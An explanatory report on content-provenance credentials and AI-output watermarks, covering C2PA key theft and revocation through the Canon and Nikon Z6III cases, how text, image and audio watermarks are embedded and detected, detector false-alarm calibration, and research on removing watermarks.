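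A website owner can install a new certificate in an afternoon, but nobody can re-sign millions of pictures that strangers have copied. If an authority is merely careless, as Google judged Entrust to be, checking tools can accept its older signatures and reject the new ones. After a breach like DigiNotar's, nobody can tell from the authority's own records which certificates are legitimate, so genuine photographs would lose their proof along with the fakes. Independent timestamps could preserve the proof for photographs signed before the break-in. That protection is weaker if the same company issues the certificates and the timestamps, as DigiCert can for C2PA, because one intruder might compromise both systems.

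C2PA's authorities also have a harder job. A web authority mainly has to confirm that a customer controls a domain name, which software can test in seconds and repeat every few weeks. A C2PA authority has to vouch that a product keeps its key safe, and many of these products are cameras and phones whose owners may want to misuse them.

The web's certificate system survived these failures. Browsers removed Symantec, once the source of nearly a third of certificates, and people went on banking online. Serrano and colleagues cite research showing that faulty certificates became much rarer in the years before their study. One breach therefore doesn't make a trust list worthless. But the web recovered because a few browser makers could refuse certificates on everyone's behalf and had commercial reasons to protect their users.

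Removing an authority from C2PA's trust list would be less disruptive now than removing one from the web was in 2011, because few pictures carry credentials yet. A picture that loses its credential looks like most others, and viewers see no error. Strict removal will cause more disruption once newspapers and courts depend on the system, and it becomes slow when an authority has grown large, as Symantec had. To be effective, it would still need a company with a browser maker's reach, perhaps a phone manufacturer or a large social network, to check credentials by default. Otherwise, an authority that behaved as Entrust did would be removed from a list that many viewers' apps never check.

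## What happens when a provenance signing key can no longer be trusted

DigiNotar's certificates became worthless because the certificate authority itself had failed. A C2PA signature can become worthless even when the authority does its job properly, because a thief may copy the signing key, someone may get a genuine camera or service to sign a false file, or the signer may be dishonest.

### Three ways a genuine signature can mislead

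A thief who has copied a signing key can attach a valid manifest to any file and write anything in that manifest. With a camera maker's key, the thief can give an AI-generated picture of a riot a record that lists a camera model, a street and an hour, and every check will pass. The thief can sign only in the key owner's name. C2PA warns in its threat analysis that the forging can continue until the certificate authority revokes the certificate and whoever is checking files learns of the revocation.

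Someone who misuses a genuine product doesn't hold its key. The camera or server still writes the manifest, so the false file usually contains only the product's standard statements about its output, such as that this camera model took this picture at this time. A thief with the key could write more, but viewers rely on these standard statements. C2PA also considers an attacker who slips extra statements into the signing process. If a camera's manifest included a photographer's name, viewers might assume that the manufacturer had verified it. C2PA advises signing services to check where each request comes from and to accept only the kinds of statement that the product is meant to make.

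A dishonest signer with its own key and a certificate issued by an authority can sign any falsehood, though only under its own name. For example, a small app could label its AI pictures as photographs, and the signatures would still verify. C2PA's threat analysis sets no rules for issuing keys and points certificate authorities to the web's rules as an example, so the conformance programme has to keep such signers out.

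Replacing a stolen key repairs the damage once the signer has fixed the vulnerability the thief used. If the problem is a flawed camera, the manufacturer has to fix the camera, because the flaw would allow the same misuse of a new key. If the signer is dishonest, the only remedy is to stop certifying it.

Revocation can hurt honest users in all these cases. If several users or products share a key, revoking its certificate may invalidate everyone's files. Some certificates cannot be revoked. C2PA says the certificate authority may then have to be removed from the trust list, which invalidates every manifest that depends on it.

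### Canon and Nikon before C2PA

Camera makers sold image authentication long before C2PA existed. In November 2010 the Moscow software company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the signing key from a Canon camera. According to ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), the key could sign any digital image so that it passed as an original. SecurityWeek reported that Canon's verification software accepted such images, and that the flaw affected every Canon camera made up to then with the authentication feature. News agencies including the Associated Press used Canon's system.

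About half a year later, ElcomSoft announced a similar weakness in Nikon's system and said that Canon had still done nothing about the first one.

In May, Canon began introducing a C2PA system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). It works with two cameras, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. The system issues certificates and applies trusted timestamps, so if a key leaked, its certificate could be revoked and older pictures could be judged by their timestamps.

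### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new firmware (built-in software) for its Z6III camera. The Z6III became the first Nikon product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which signs photographs using the C2PA standard. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust.

Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack found that the camera could combine an existing picture with a new one and sign the result without checking where the existing picture had come from. He had not broken the cryptography or extracted a key. In his first test, everything visible in the signed image came from a second Z6III that did not have the provenance function switched on. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site accepted the image, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant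 Security Vulnerability*.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, apologised, and promised an update once it had fixed the fault. Its notice appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Horshack then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

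Nikon then told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The credentials on pictures already taken were, in Nikon's words, "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance", so photographers who had used the feature honestly lost their proof too. Giving each camera its own key doesn't help when every camera has the same flaw.

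Even then, false signatures were possible. As PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explained, the suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, so an owner who wanted to forge pictures had a reason not to connect it.

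Checking tools also kept accepting the pictures because, by default, they did not look up whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced the lookup, his images failed, as they should have. He asked the developers to make the lookup the default and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

Nikon controlled its own checking site and switched off C2PA checks there for all its cameras, according to heise's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*. C2PA's rules already covered revocation and the gap was in the tools, although the heise columnist thought C2PA probably had no plan for a general recall of certificates. The column was probably right that few fake photographs resulted, because hardly anyone used the credentials yet.

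Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported on 25 August 2026 that the service was still disabled. In October Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III. The changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include support for more lenses and a fix for overexposed photos, but nothing about provenance. PetaPixel had suggested in 2025 that the camera simply not sign combined pictures, which looks like a small fix next to a suspension of at least a year.

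### Four files and one stolen key

Suppose a thief copies a camera maker's signing key on 1 March, and the certificate authority learns of the theft and revokes the certificate on 1 June. Between those dates, every checking tool accepts files the thief signs with the key, because the authority has not yet revoked the certificate. From 1 June, the result for an older file depends on its signing date and whether anyone can prove that date.

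As with signed software, the authority has to choose the date from which signatures are no longer valid. It can use 1 June, when it acted, or 1 March, when the key was stolen, if it knows that date. The table compares four files under each choice, assuming that the tool only compares a file's trusted timestamp with the revocation date and that the certificate has not yet expired.

| File | Revocation dated 1 June | Revocation dated 1 March | Tool that does not look up revocation |
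|---|---|---|---|
| Honest photo, February, trusted timestamp | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Honest photo, April, trusted timestamp | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Forged photo, April, trusted timestamp | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Any photo without a timestamp | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

The February photo is safe because an independent timestamp service has certified that its signature existed before the theft. If that service were compromised, it could certify false dates, and verification tools might miss this because C2PA doesn't require them to check whether the service's certificate has been revoked.

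No tool can tell the two April photos apart, because both have signatures from the same key and accurate timestamps. Someone checking either file can conclude only that the camera maker's product or the thief signed it. To find out which, they need evidence from outside the file. A company that signs on its own servers could keep a list of everything it has signed, and a forgery made with a copied key would not be on it. But if the intruder had used the company's signing service, the forgery would be on the list too. A camera that signs offline leaves no central record.

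The authority's choice of date therefore determines whether honest photographers or viewers are harmed. For news and legal evidence, the earlier date seems better. A photographer whose credential fails can still vouch for a picture and show other frames from the same scene, whereas a viewer who sees a valid credential on a forgery has no reason to ask for more evidence. But if the authority doesn't know when the key was stolen, the only fully safe date is the day it issued the certificate, and the February photo would fail too.

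A photo without a timestamp could be an honest one from February or a forgery from last week. The manifest may include the signer's own record of the signing time, but someone with a stolen key can write any date there, so C2PA does not accept it in place of a trusted timestamp. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, an honest photographer whose camera was offline when they took the picture can add a timestamp later, but only the later date counts. If they add it on 20 February, the photo is as safe as the first one in the table. If they add it in May, the photo is in the same position as the April photos, and a timestamp added after 1 June comes too late.

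As a further safeguard, C2PA lets software ask the certificate authority, before signing, whether the certificate is still good and store the signed answer in the file. A tool can later use that answer without going online. But the authority can't report a theft it doesn't know about, so if the theft is still undiscovered in April, an answer obtained then will show the certificate as good, even if the thief requested it. If the file also has a valid timestamp, C2PA's rules accept the stored answer as proof that the certificate had not been revoked at the time of signing. The authority may later invalidate signatures made since 1 March, but a tool that relies on the stored answer won't receive that update.

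All this depends on the key having once been safe. Nikon's never was, because the signing feature had the flaw from the start. A timestamp from the first day could show when a Z6III had signed a picture, but not whether the camera had taken it. Timestamps do not help with a dishonest signer either, because an early date does not make the signer's statements true.

### What C2PA promises about older files

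C2PA has long told users that a manifest will outlast its signing certificate. Versions 1.0 and 1.3 of the C2PA specification gave the example of a photograph from a signing camera, whose manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". In the threat analysis for version 2.0, C2PA went further and said that tools could validate manifests indefinitely even if the signing credentials later expired or were revoked.

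C2PA's rules were stricter than the promise in the threat analysis. Under version 2.0, C2PA counted a signer as trusted only if the checking tool had not rejected its certificate as revoked. The threat analysis itself warned that removing an authority from the trust list would invalidate every manifest under it. The promise holds for a file signed and timestamped before the revocation date, if its authority is still on the list, but not for a file signed after that date or one without a timestamp.

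A later version 2 text describes the procedure in much more detail. C2PA tells signing software to store the authority's answer where it can. It forbids that software to use full lists of revoked certificates, which can be slow to download and too large to put in a file. An authority with doubts about a certificate can also suspend it temporarily. If the authority later lifts the suspension, tools must treat the certificate as if it had never been revoked.

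If a file has no usable stored answer, a tool may ask the authority directly. C2PA made this query optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A tool that skips the query records that in its results but doesn't reject the file.

The rule for tools that query the authority has a flaw. If the authority replies that it has revoked the certificate, an older file remains valid only if its timestamp is earlier than the revocation and also falls within the period the reply covers, which is usually a few days. A tool that checked the February photo in July would get a reply covering a few days in July, so on a literal reading it should reject the photo. The same wording would reject an old timestamped photo even if nobody had ever revoked the certificate, which suggests a drafting mistake. One developer could reasonably ignore the second condition while another might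 follow it, and their tools would then disagree about the February photo. The rule for stored replies avoids this problem because it accepts timestamps earlier than the reply.

### What checking tools do

Most of this matters only if tools check for revocation. The Content Authenticity Initiative's open-source toolkit is a common way to read C2PA files, and more than a year after Horshack's request, it still did not query the authority by default. The Initiative's *Settings reference*, as it stood in November 2026, shows that the toolkit first looks for an answer stored in the file. If the signature has no stored answer, the toolkit queries the authority only if a developer has turned that on. Developers can also make it query the authority first every time, which would catch a revocation that the authority had backdated to 1 March, but that option is also off by default.

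Other developers have made similar choices. Encypher's checking software never goes online and relies on stored answers to check for revocation. The company presents this as an advantage because the software works offline and gives the same result for the same file whenever the trust lists and checking date are the same. A newsroom that needs to repeat a check in court might value that, but such a tool can't detect that an authority revoked a certificate last week. According to a comment in checking code that Google hosts, the C2PA rules treat one stored "good" answer as enough.

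This arrangement affects cameras most. A camera in the field usually has no connection when it signs, so it can't get and store its certificate's revocation status. A tool that doesn't go online then can't tell whether the certificate has been revoked. Nikon's certificates could be revoked in an afternoon, but a viewer using default settings would still see a valid credential on the image of the flying pug.

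Checking a certificate's status online has much the same drawbacks for media files as for websites. The web's solution is certificates that expire quickly, but their expiry does not invalidate a file that already has a timestamp. A verification tool could regularly download a compact list of revoked certificates and check it privately. C2PA's ban on such lists applies to signing software, so it would not prevent this.

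### A camera maker's key or an AI provider's key

The harm a stolen key does depends on what people infer from the signer's name. With a camera maker's key, an invented picture can pass as a photograph. According to SecurityWeek's report on the Canon flaw, courts and insurers may treat an image shown to be genuine as indisputable evidence. A forged credential therefore does the most damage where people rely on credentials, and the fake may succeed before anyone discovers the theft.

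An AI provider's key would be more useful for discrediting real pictures. A thief could sign a genuine photograph of a shelled hospital as the output of an image generator. The photographer might refute the label with the original file, especially if it had a camera credential and an earlier timestamp. A witness who filmed the scene on an ordinary phone would have much less evidence that the footage was real.

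A forger does not need a stolen key to mislead viewers about a real photograph. As Young and colleagues described, someone can ask an AI tool for a trivial edit to the photograph and receive an accurate credential that viewers misread. Stealing the provider's key would give the forger some control over the credential's wording and leave the pixels untouched, but the effect on a casual viewer would be much the same. A leaked camera key does more harm per file than a leaked provider key, because the nearest substitute for it is to photograph a screen, which may leave visible traces and does not give the forger control over every pixel.

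When the authority revokes the certificate, an AI provider could lose the labels on millions of images at once, whereas a camera maker that gives each device its own key loses only one camera's credentials. People who take a missing label to mean a real photograph would then be wrong about all of the provider's affected images. A watermark in the same image could still identify it, since a watermark doesn't depend on a certificate. The provider could also reduce the loss by changing its key often. If it used a new key every week and caught a theft promptly, it would lose about a week's labels.

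## How watermarks are put into content and detected

A watermark is a pattern that would rarely arise by chance. How reliable a detection is depends on how the provider created the pattern and how much content the detector analyzes.

### Marking text with a green list

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Text watermarks usually work at this step, so the provider doesn't have to retrain the model.

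*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that favours certain tokens as the model generates text. Before choosing each token, the software combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount. At the strength used in the main test, this multiplies a green token's weight by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely words for a cold day and only "grey" is green, the software picks "grey" over "overcast" about 88% of the time. The lists change with the preceding token, so the text doesn't favour "grey" throughout.

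The watermark has very little effect when the model is almost certain of the next word. If the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance after "Barack", "Obama" still appears more than 99% of the time when it is red. An earlier version of the method banned red words outright, which would have forced the model to write something else.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It works through the text, recreates the green list at each position from the preceding token, and counts the green tokens. Someone who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures the excess with this formula:

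z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

G is the number of green tokens in the text, T is the number of tokens counted, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from γT. So z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

Suppose γ is 0.5, each word is one token, and a 200-word text has 130 green words. An unmarked text of that length would have about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Roughly 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A 40-word text with 26 green words has the same 65% share, but its z is only about 1.9, and roughly 1 in 35 unmarked texts would score that high. The formula is less accurate for short texts, and an exact count gives about 1 in 25.

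These odds have different consequences for a teacher checking one essay and a platform checking millions of posts. If a platform checked 10 million human-written posts of 200 words and flagged any with a z of 4.2 or more, it would wrongly flag about 110. If the posts were 40 words long and it flagged any with a z of 1.9 or more, it would wrongly flag almost 300,000. If it required a z of 4.2 for short posts too, it would miss most of the watermarked ones. At 65% green, a text needs about 180 words to reach a z of 4 on average. The EU code's 200-token minimum avoids the worst of this problem.

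Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens from a small language model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens. At a threshold of z = 4, where the formula predicts about 3 false alarms per 100,000 texts, the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. When the researchers excluded the quarter in which the model had the least choice of words, it caught every remaining passage. The model had memorised some of the missed passages from human writing.

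Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name 30 times gets 30 green words from one coincidence. Counting each pair of words only once fixes this.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

A green list changes how often the model uses certain words, even averaged over all possible keys. Suppose an unusual word has a 1% chance and one ordinary word has the other 99%. When only the unusual word is green, its chance rises to about 7%. When only the ordinary word is green, the unusual word's chance can fall by at most one percentage point. Averaged over all combinations of green and non-green, the unusual word's chance more than doubles, to about 2.3%.

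SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, avoids this. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token through a knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a random seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
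3. The software draws candidates at random from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may enter many times.
4. It pairs the candidates, and in each pair the one with the higher score for that round goes through. It settles ties at random.
5. The winners meet in new pairs, with new scores, until one is left. That token goes into the text.

Suppose a tournament has one round and two candidates. Each candidate is equally likely to be "overcast" or "grey", and only "grey" has a score of 1. "Grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its chance is 75%. With a different key or different preceding words, "overcast" might have the 1 instead, and the chance of "grey" would fall to 25%. These effects cancel out, so on average "grey" still has a 50% chance and the unusual word still has a 1% chance.

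The detector recomputes the scores for every token and averages them over all the rounds. Unmarked text should average about 0.5 and marked text somewhat more. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Further rounds add evidence, but each leaves less randomness in the model's choice of token, so later rounds add less. The detector can return no verdict when the score is unclear, which reduces errors on the remaining texts.

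A drawback of the method is that people who ask the same question will get more similar answers than they would without the watermark, though a reader of a single answer wouldn't notice. Repeated phrases within one answer could also make the text loop, so the software leaves out the watermark when the same four tokens have already come up.

Google tested how watermarking affects quality by sending some Gemini users' questions to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up differed by 0.01% and the share that were thumbs-down by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test with a different model, people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference. These results are good evidence that users don't notice the watermark. The live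 test measured only ratings, not how often a detector finds the watermark.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Before that, the United Nations University had inferred that Claude probably used a green list, but labelled this informed speculation. Anthropic's account should take precedence because outsiders were reasoning from published research on other systems. The difference matters to users who worry about quality, since a green list makes some unlikely words more common and SynthID-Text's standard setting does not.

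By November, Anthropic listed text watermarks for its newest models and several older ones. One older model, Sonnet 4.6, may not carry the watermark reliably when a developer changes certain settings.

Outsiders can't check how Anthropic has set up the watermark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) sorts the public claims about Claude's watermark by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can confirm that Claude's text has no hidden characters. To test quality or detection on Claude itself, researchers would need matched outputs with and without the watermark, or a detector that gives scores. Anthropic's assurance that the watermark can't identify a user is even harder to verify. The published method puts no user information in the text, but a provider could in principle give each customer a different key and see which one matched, and only an audit of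 the keys could rule that out.

The researchers tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark changed quality no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. The watermark's detection accuracy in code was close to chance.

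### Why facts, code and light edits carry so little

The result on code is poor because these watermarks can use only the choices that the model leaves open. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which the only right word is "Mathematica". Code has many such points, because a different term could break the program. Comments in code leave more room for a watermark.

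Entropy, the standard measure of how open a choice is, makes the limit precise. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy. If the model is 99.9% sure of a word and has one alternative, the choice has about 0.011 bits, so it takes nearly 90 such words to match one open choice. *TextSeal2* (2026) proves that a watermark that preserves the model's average probabilities can't gain more evidence from a word than the entropy it uses up, however good the detector is. Better models may make the problem worse, because Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word.

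The same limit applies when Claude edits a person's writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that press offices that use Claude only to clean up a press release could add an AI signature to it. Anthropic later explained that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. When Claude proofreads a text, it copies nearly all the words from the author and so chooses very few itself.

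Under the green-list formula, a few corrections add little to the detection score, although Claude uses a different method. Suppose someone writes a 1,000-word press release and an AI model changes 30 words. The other 970 words would include about 485 green ones by chance. Even if all 30 corrections were green, the total would be 515 and z would be about 0.95, a score that about one in six unmarked texts would reach. A translation carries the full mark because the model chooses every word. Axios's warning therefore holds for translations and heavy rewriting, but much less for proofreading.

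### OpenAI's and Mistral's text marks

OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain, which it published on 5 October 2026. It builds on Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal, in which the key and the preceding words fully determine each word the model picks. That gives a strong signal, but the model tends to answer the same question in the same words. textGrain uses only a set share of the entropy at each step, and ordinary randomness decides the rest. This keeps the answers more varied, but *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) shows that it also makes the watermark harder to find.

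*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), in China Science Daily, reports OpenAI's results for psychology texts at a 1% false alarm rate. The detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages and about 80% of 200-token ones, but it did noticeably worse on mathematics. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

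On 2 December the French company Mistral published its own text watermark. Its paper *Keyrings and TextOrca* gives detection rates of 91–95% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with the 1% OpenAI used. Mistral and OpenAI tested different models and texts, so the figures don't show whose watermark is better.

### When a 1% false alarm rate is not 1%

All these detection rates assume that the detector keeps to its stated false alarm rate. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that many detectors do not. They tested text and image watermark detectors on unmarked content with up to 1,000 keys. The advertised false alarm rate was 1%, but the actual rate was above 40% for some combinations of key and content.

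One reason a detector can wrongly flag more human text than its guarantee suggests is that the guarantee may hold only on average over all possible keys, while a provider uses one key for everything. For example, if 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false positive rate is 1%. But a provider that draws one of the bad keys will wrongly flag one human text in ten until it changes the key. In the researchers' reconstruction of OpenAI's detector, the average false positive rate stayed near 1%, but the rate for some keys was well above that.

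The version of SynthID-Text that Google probably uses relies on a trained detector whose scores have no known distribution for human text. The provider therefore has to run it on a sample of unmarked writing and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of the sample. This works if the texts people later check resemble the sample. When Dao and colleagues tested the detector on unmarked Python code, it missed the 1% target with every key. *TextSeal* (2026) also reports that the trained detector gets much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. A SynthID-Text flag on a program is almost no evidence of a watermark, because the detector performs poorly on marked code and raises extra false alarms on unmarked code. The detectors that Google and Anthropic run may be better calibrated, but neither company has published its calibration.

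For detectors whose false alarm guarantee holds only on average across keys, Dao and colleagues propose a much stricter threshold. A provider that wants a 1% false alarm rate could set the average at 0.0025%. At most 1 key in 200 could then have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. In the green-list scheme, that means a z threshold of about 4.1. The 200-word text with 130 green words would still be flagged, but many shorter marked texts would not. This correction doesn't work for SynthID-Text's trained detector, and they advise against relying on such detectors where a false accusation would do serious harm.

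### Marks added after generation and marks built in

Developers can mark images, audio and video by altering the finished file or by changing how the model generates it.

To mark a finished picture, a provider can use a pair of neural networks trained together. An encoder makes tiny changes to the picture, and a decoder learns to recognise them even after someone has compressed or resized the picture. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's image watermark, which works this way. The encoder runs separately from the image generator, so a company can use the same watermark with any model. The drawbacks are that the encoder has to process every picture and that its changes must not be visible. VideoSeal uses a similar pair of networks for video.

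Many of these marks carry a string of bits, and the decoder counts how many match the provider's string. The arithmetic is the same as for green words. With 100 bits, an unmarked picture should match about 50 by chance, and 70 matches would give a z-score of 4. This assumes that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture are as random as coin tosses, but neural networks often favour particular patterns.

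The way a watermark is added during generation depends on the type of model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over many steps. The Tree-Ring method hides a pattern in the starting noise, and the detector runs the process backwards to look for it. Other methods change the model's parameters so that its pictures come out marked, which matters most for open-weight models.

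*Luminark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead steers the model as it generates an image. It divides the image into small squares, and a secret pattern sets whether each one should be brighter or darker than a secret threshold. The detector counts the squares that match the pattern. The method worked on nine models of several types. Its false alarm guarantee is an average over random patterns, so it has the weakness that Dao and colleagues identified. For example, an all-white page is brighter than every threshold, so with a 1% target, up to about 1 pattern in 100 would flag every all-white page, and the others would never flag one.

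Some image generators produce a picture as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces text, so a green list can work for them too. However, a detector sees only the finished picture and has to convert it back into tokens, which may not match the originals. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) tested this and found that about a third of the image tokens came out different, compared with 0.5% for text. After cropping, almost none of the image tokens matched.

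The researchers retrained the software that converts between pictures and tokens. They also added a second watermark after generation, used only to reveal whether someone has flipped, rotated or cropped the picture, so that the detector can undo the change. The table gives the share of watermarked items detected at a 1% false-alarm rate. The image results come from 1,000 small pictures made by one model, and the audio results come from 12-second clips of synthetic speech.

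| Mark | Type | Unaltered | Compression, blur, noise or filtering | Cropping, rotation or flipping; changes in timing for audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list on image tokens, basic | Built in | 99% | 26% | 1% |
| Green list on image tokens, improved | Built in, plus an added mark | 98% | 83% | 82% |
| TrustMark (images) | Added after | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| WAM (images) | Added after | 100% | 89% | 98% |
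| Green list on audio tokens, improved | Built in | 99% | 80% | 24% |
| AudioSeal (audio) | Added after | 100% | 84% | 55% |

Every mark is detected almost perfectly in unaltered files, so a detection rate for fresh output is a poor guide to how a mark will do on social media. Under ordinary handling, marks added after generation mostly did as well as built-in marks or better. The argument for built-in marks depends more on deliberate removal, which the built-in image mark generally resisted better. Marks did worst in speech, where a change in timing defeated the built-in mark in about three out of four clips and AudioSeal in almost half.

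### A separate key for every provider

Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text, but a detector using Anthropic's key can't find the watermark in Gemini's text. Someone with an anonymous text would therefore have to check with each company, if it gave them access, and each check adds to the chance of a false positive. If four detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, almost 4% of human-written texts would trigger at least one of them.

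## How well watermarks resist removal and forgery

Watermark detectors do well on fresh output, but people edit, compress or repost most content before anyone checks it. *SynthID-Image*, a Google DeepMind paper, separates everyday changes from malicious ones. Phones, apps and upload forms make everyday changes, such as resizing, compression and filters, and a watermark should survive these on average. A malicious user looks for whichever change defeats the detector, so the watermark has to survive the worst case. Google tests its image watermark against 30 basic everyday changes. According to the paper, perfect security against malicious changes is impossible, and Google tries to make attacks as difficult and expensive as it can.

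### Ordinary handling

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev et al., 2026) tested 32 image watermarks on about 2.8 million processed images, using 34 kinds of alteration, from routine compression to methods designed to erase watermarks. Many of the newer watermarks survived moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. But many of the same watermarks broke when the image was rotated by anything other than a quarter turn, as someone might do to straighten a horizon.

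Rotation does so much damage because many detectors look for each part of the pattern in a particular place. The loss can be abrupt. In one example from Jovanović and colleagues, the chance that an unmarked image would match the watermark equally well was about 5 in 10³⁸. Mirroring the picture raised that chance to 66%, which is no evidence of a watermark. Once their software detected and reversed the flip, the chance returned to its original value. Abud and colleagues also found that watermarks with some means of realigning the picture withstood rotation better.

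WARP's detection rates assume a false alarm rate of 0.01%, which it calculates by treating the bits in an unmarked picture as coin tosses. That assumption often fails for real detectors, so some watermarks may look better in WARP than in use.

Translation is the hardest everyday change for a text watermark to survive. Putting a marked English paragraph through an unmarked translator changes every word and leaves nothing of the original pattern. Paraphrasing is less thorough. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier tests in which paraphrases had mixed success because they often left some phrases intact or made the writing worse. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* describes severe losses in detectability after several rounds of translation or paraphrase, and in passages shorter than 60 tokens.

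A text watermark's resistance to editing and forgery depends partly on how many preceding tokens determine its pattern. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) explains that a pattern that depends on only a few tokens recurs often, so an outsider can learn it from marked text and forge it. A pattern that depends on many tokens is harder to learn, but changing any one of them disturbs it.

Under the green-list formula, a 200-word text with 130 green words has a z of 4.2. Suppose an editor changes every tenth word. If each green list depends on one preceding word, each change spoils the evidence at two positions, and z falls to about 3.4. If it depends on four preceding words, the number SynthID-Text uses, each change spoils five positions, and z falls to about 2.1. Longer texts offset much of this loss. With the same share of green words and the same editing, a 1,000-word text would still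 have a z of about 4.7 in the four-word case.

### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang and colleagues also asked how much any watermark could resist. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only a stated set of changes, such as edits to a certain share of the words. They prove that strong watermarks cannot exist if two assumptions hold.

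Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that someone removing a watermark does not have to preserve the content. A student with a watermarked essay, for example, can hand in any other essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues first assume that the remover can tell whether a new version answers the original request at least as well as the old one. They think this is reasonable because checking work is usually no harder than producing it.

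The second assumption is that the remover can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and that a long run of such changes can lead from one good answer to any other within a practical number of steps.

Given these assumptions, the proof is fairly short. Only a small share of all the good essays on a topic can carry the mark, or the detector would often flag essays by people who had never used the model. The remover makes small changes to a marked essay, one at a time, and keeps each change only if the essay is still as good. After enough rounds, the essay is effectively a random pick from all the good ones. The changes don't depend on the secret key, so the chance that the detector flags the result falls to about its ordinary false alarm rate. The remover doesn't need the key or the detector, or even to know which watermark the provider used.

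In the simplest version of the theorem, the method succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false alarm rate, or 49.5% when ε is 1%. The probability is halved because this version applies the second assumption only to outputs of at least median quality. If that assumption holds for nearly all outputs, the probability rises to almost 99%.

The second assumption may fail for many requests, such as sums, that have only one right answer. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023), a plain-language account of the result, argues that a watermark can't work there either, because the model has no choices in which to hide it. The assumption about speed is more open to challenge. The computation needed for removal grows with the number of changes required before the starting point no longer matters, and the theorem takes that number as given. The number may be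 manageable for a short essay, but the theorem doesn't provide a figure for a ten-minute video.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks, using 200-token news passages from a small open-weight model. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list method, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. They compared these averages with a threshold of 1.645, which wrongly flags about 5% of unmarked texts. The green-list average is just below that threshold, so many individual passages probably still exceeded it. But a detector that checks many texts needs a much stricter threshold, such as 4, which few of the altered passages would reach.

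Removing the watermark seemed to reduce quality only slightly. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the texts before and after removal, on a scale from −1 (always strongly prefers the original) to +1, and the averages were between −0.07 and −0.09. This measure probably understates the damage, because it counted a slight preference for the original as zero and included only the cases where removal had worked. Removal could also change a text's meaning. One altered essay opened with the claim that "the beginner is king", which was not in the original.

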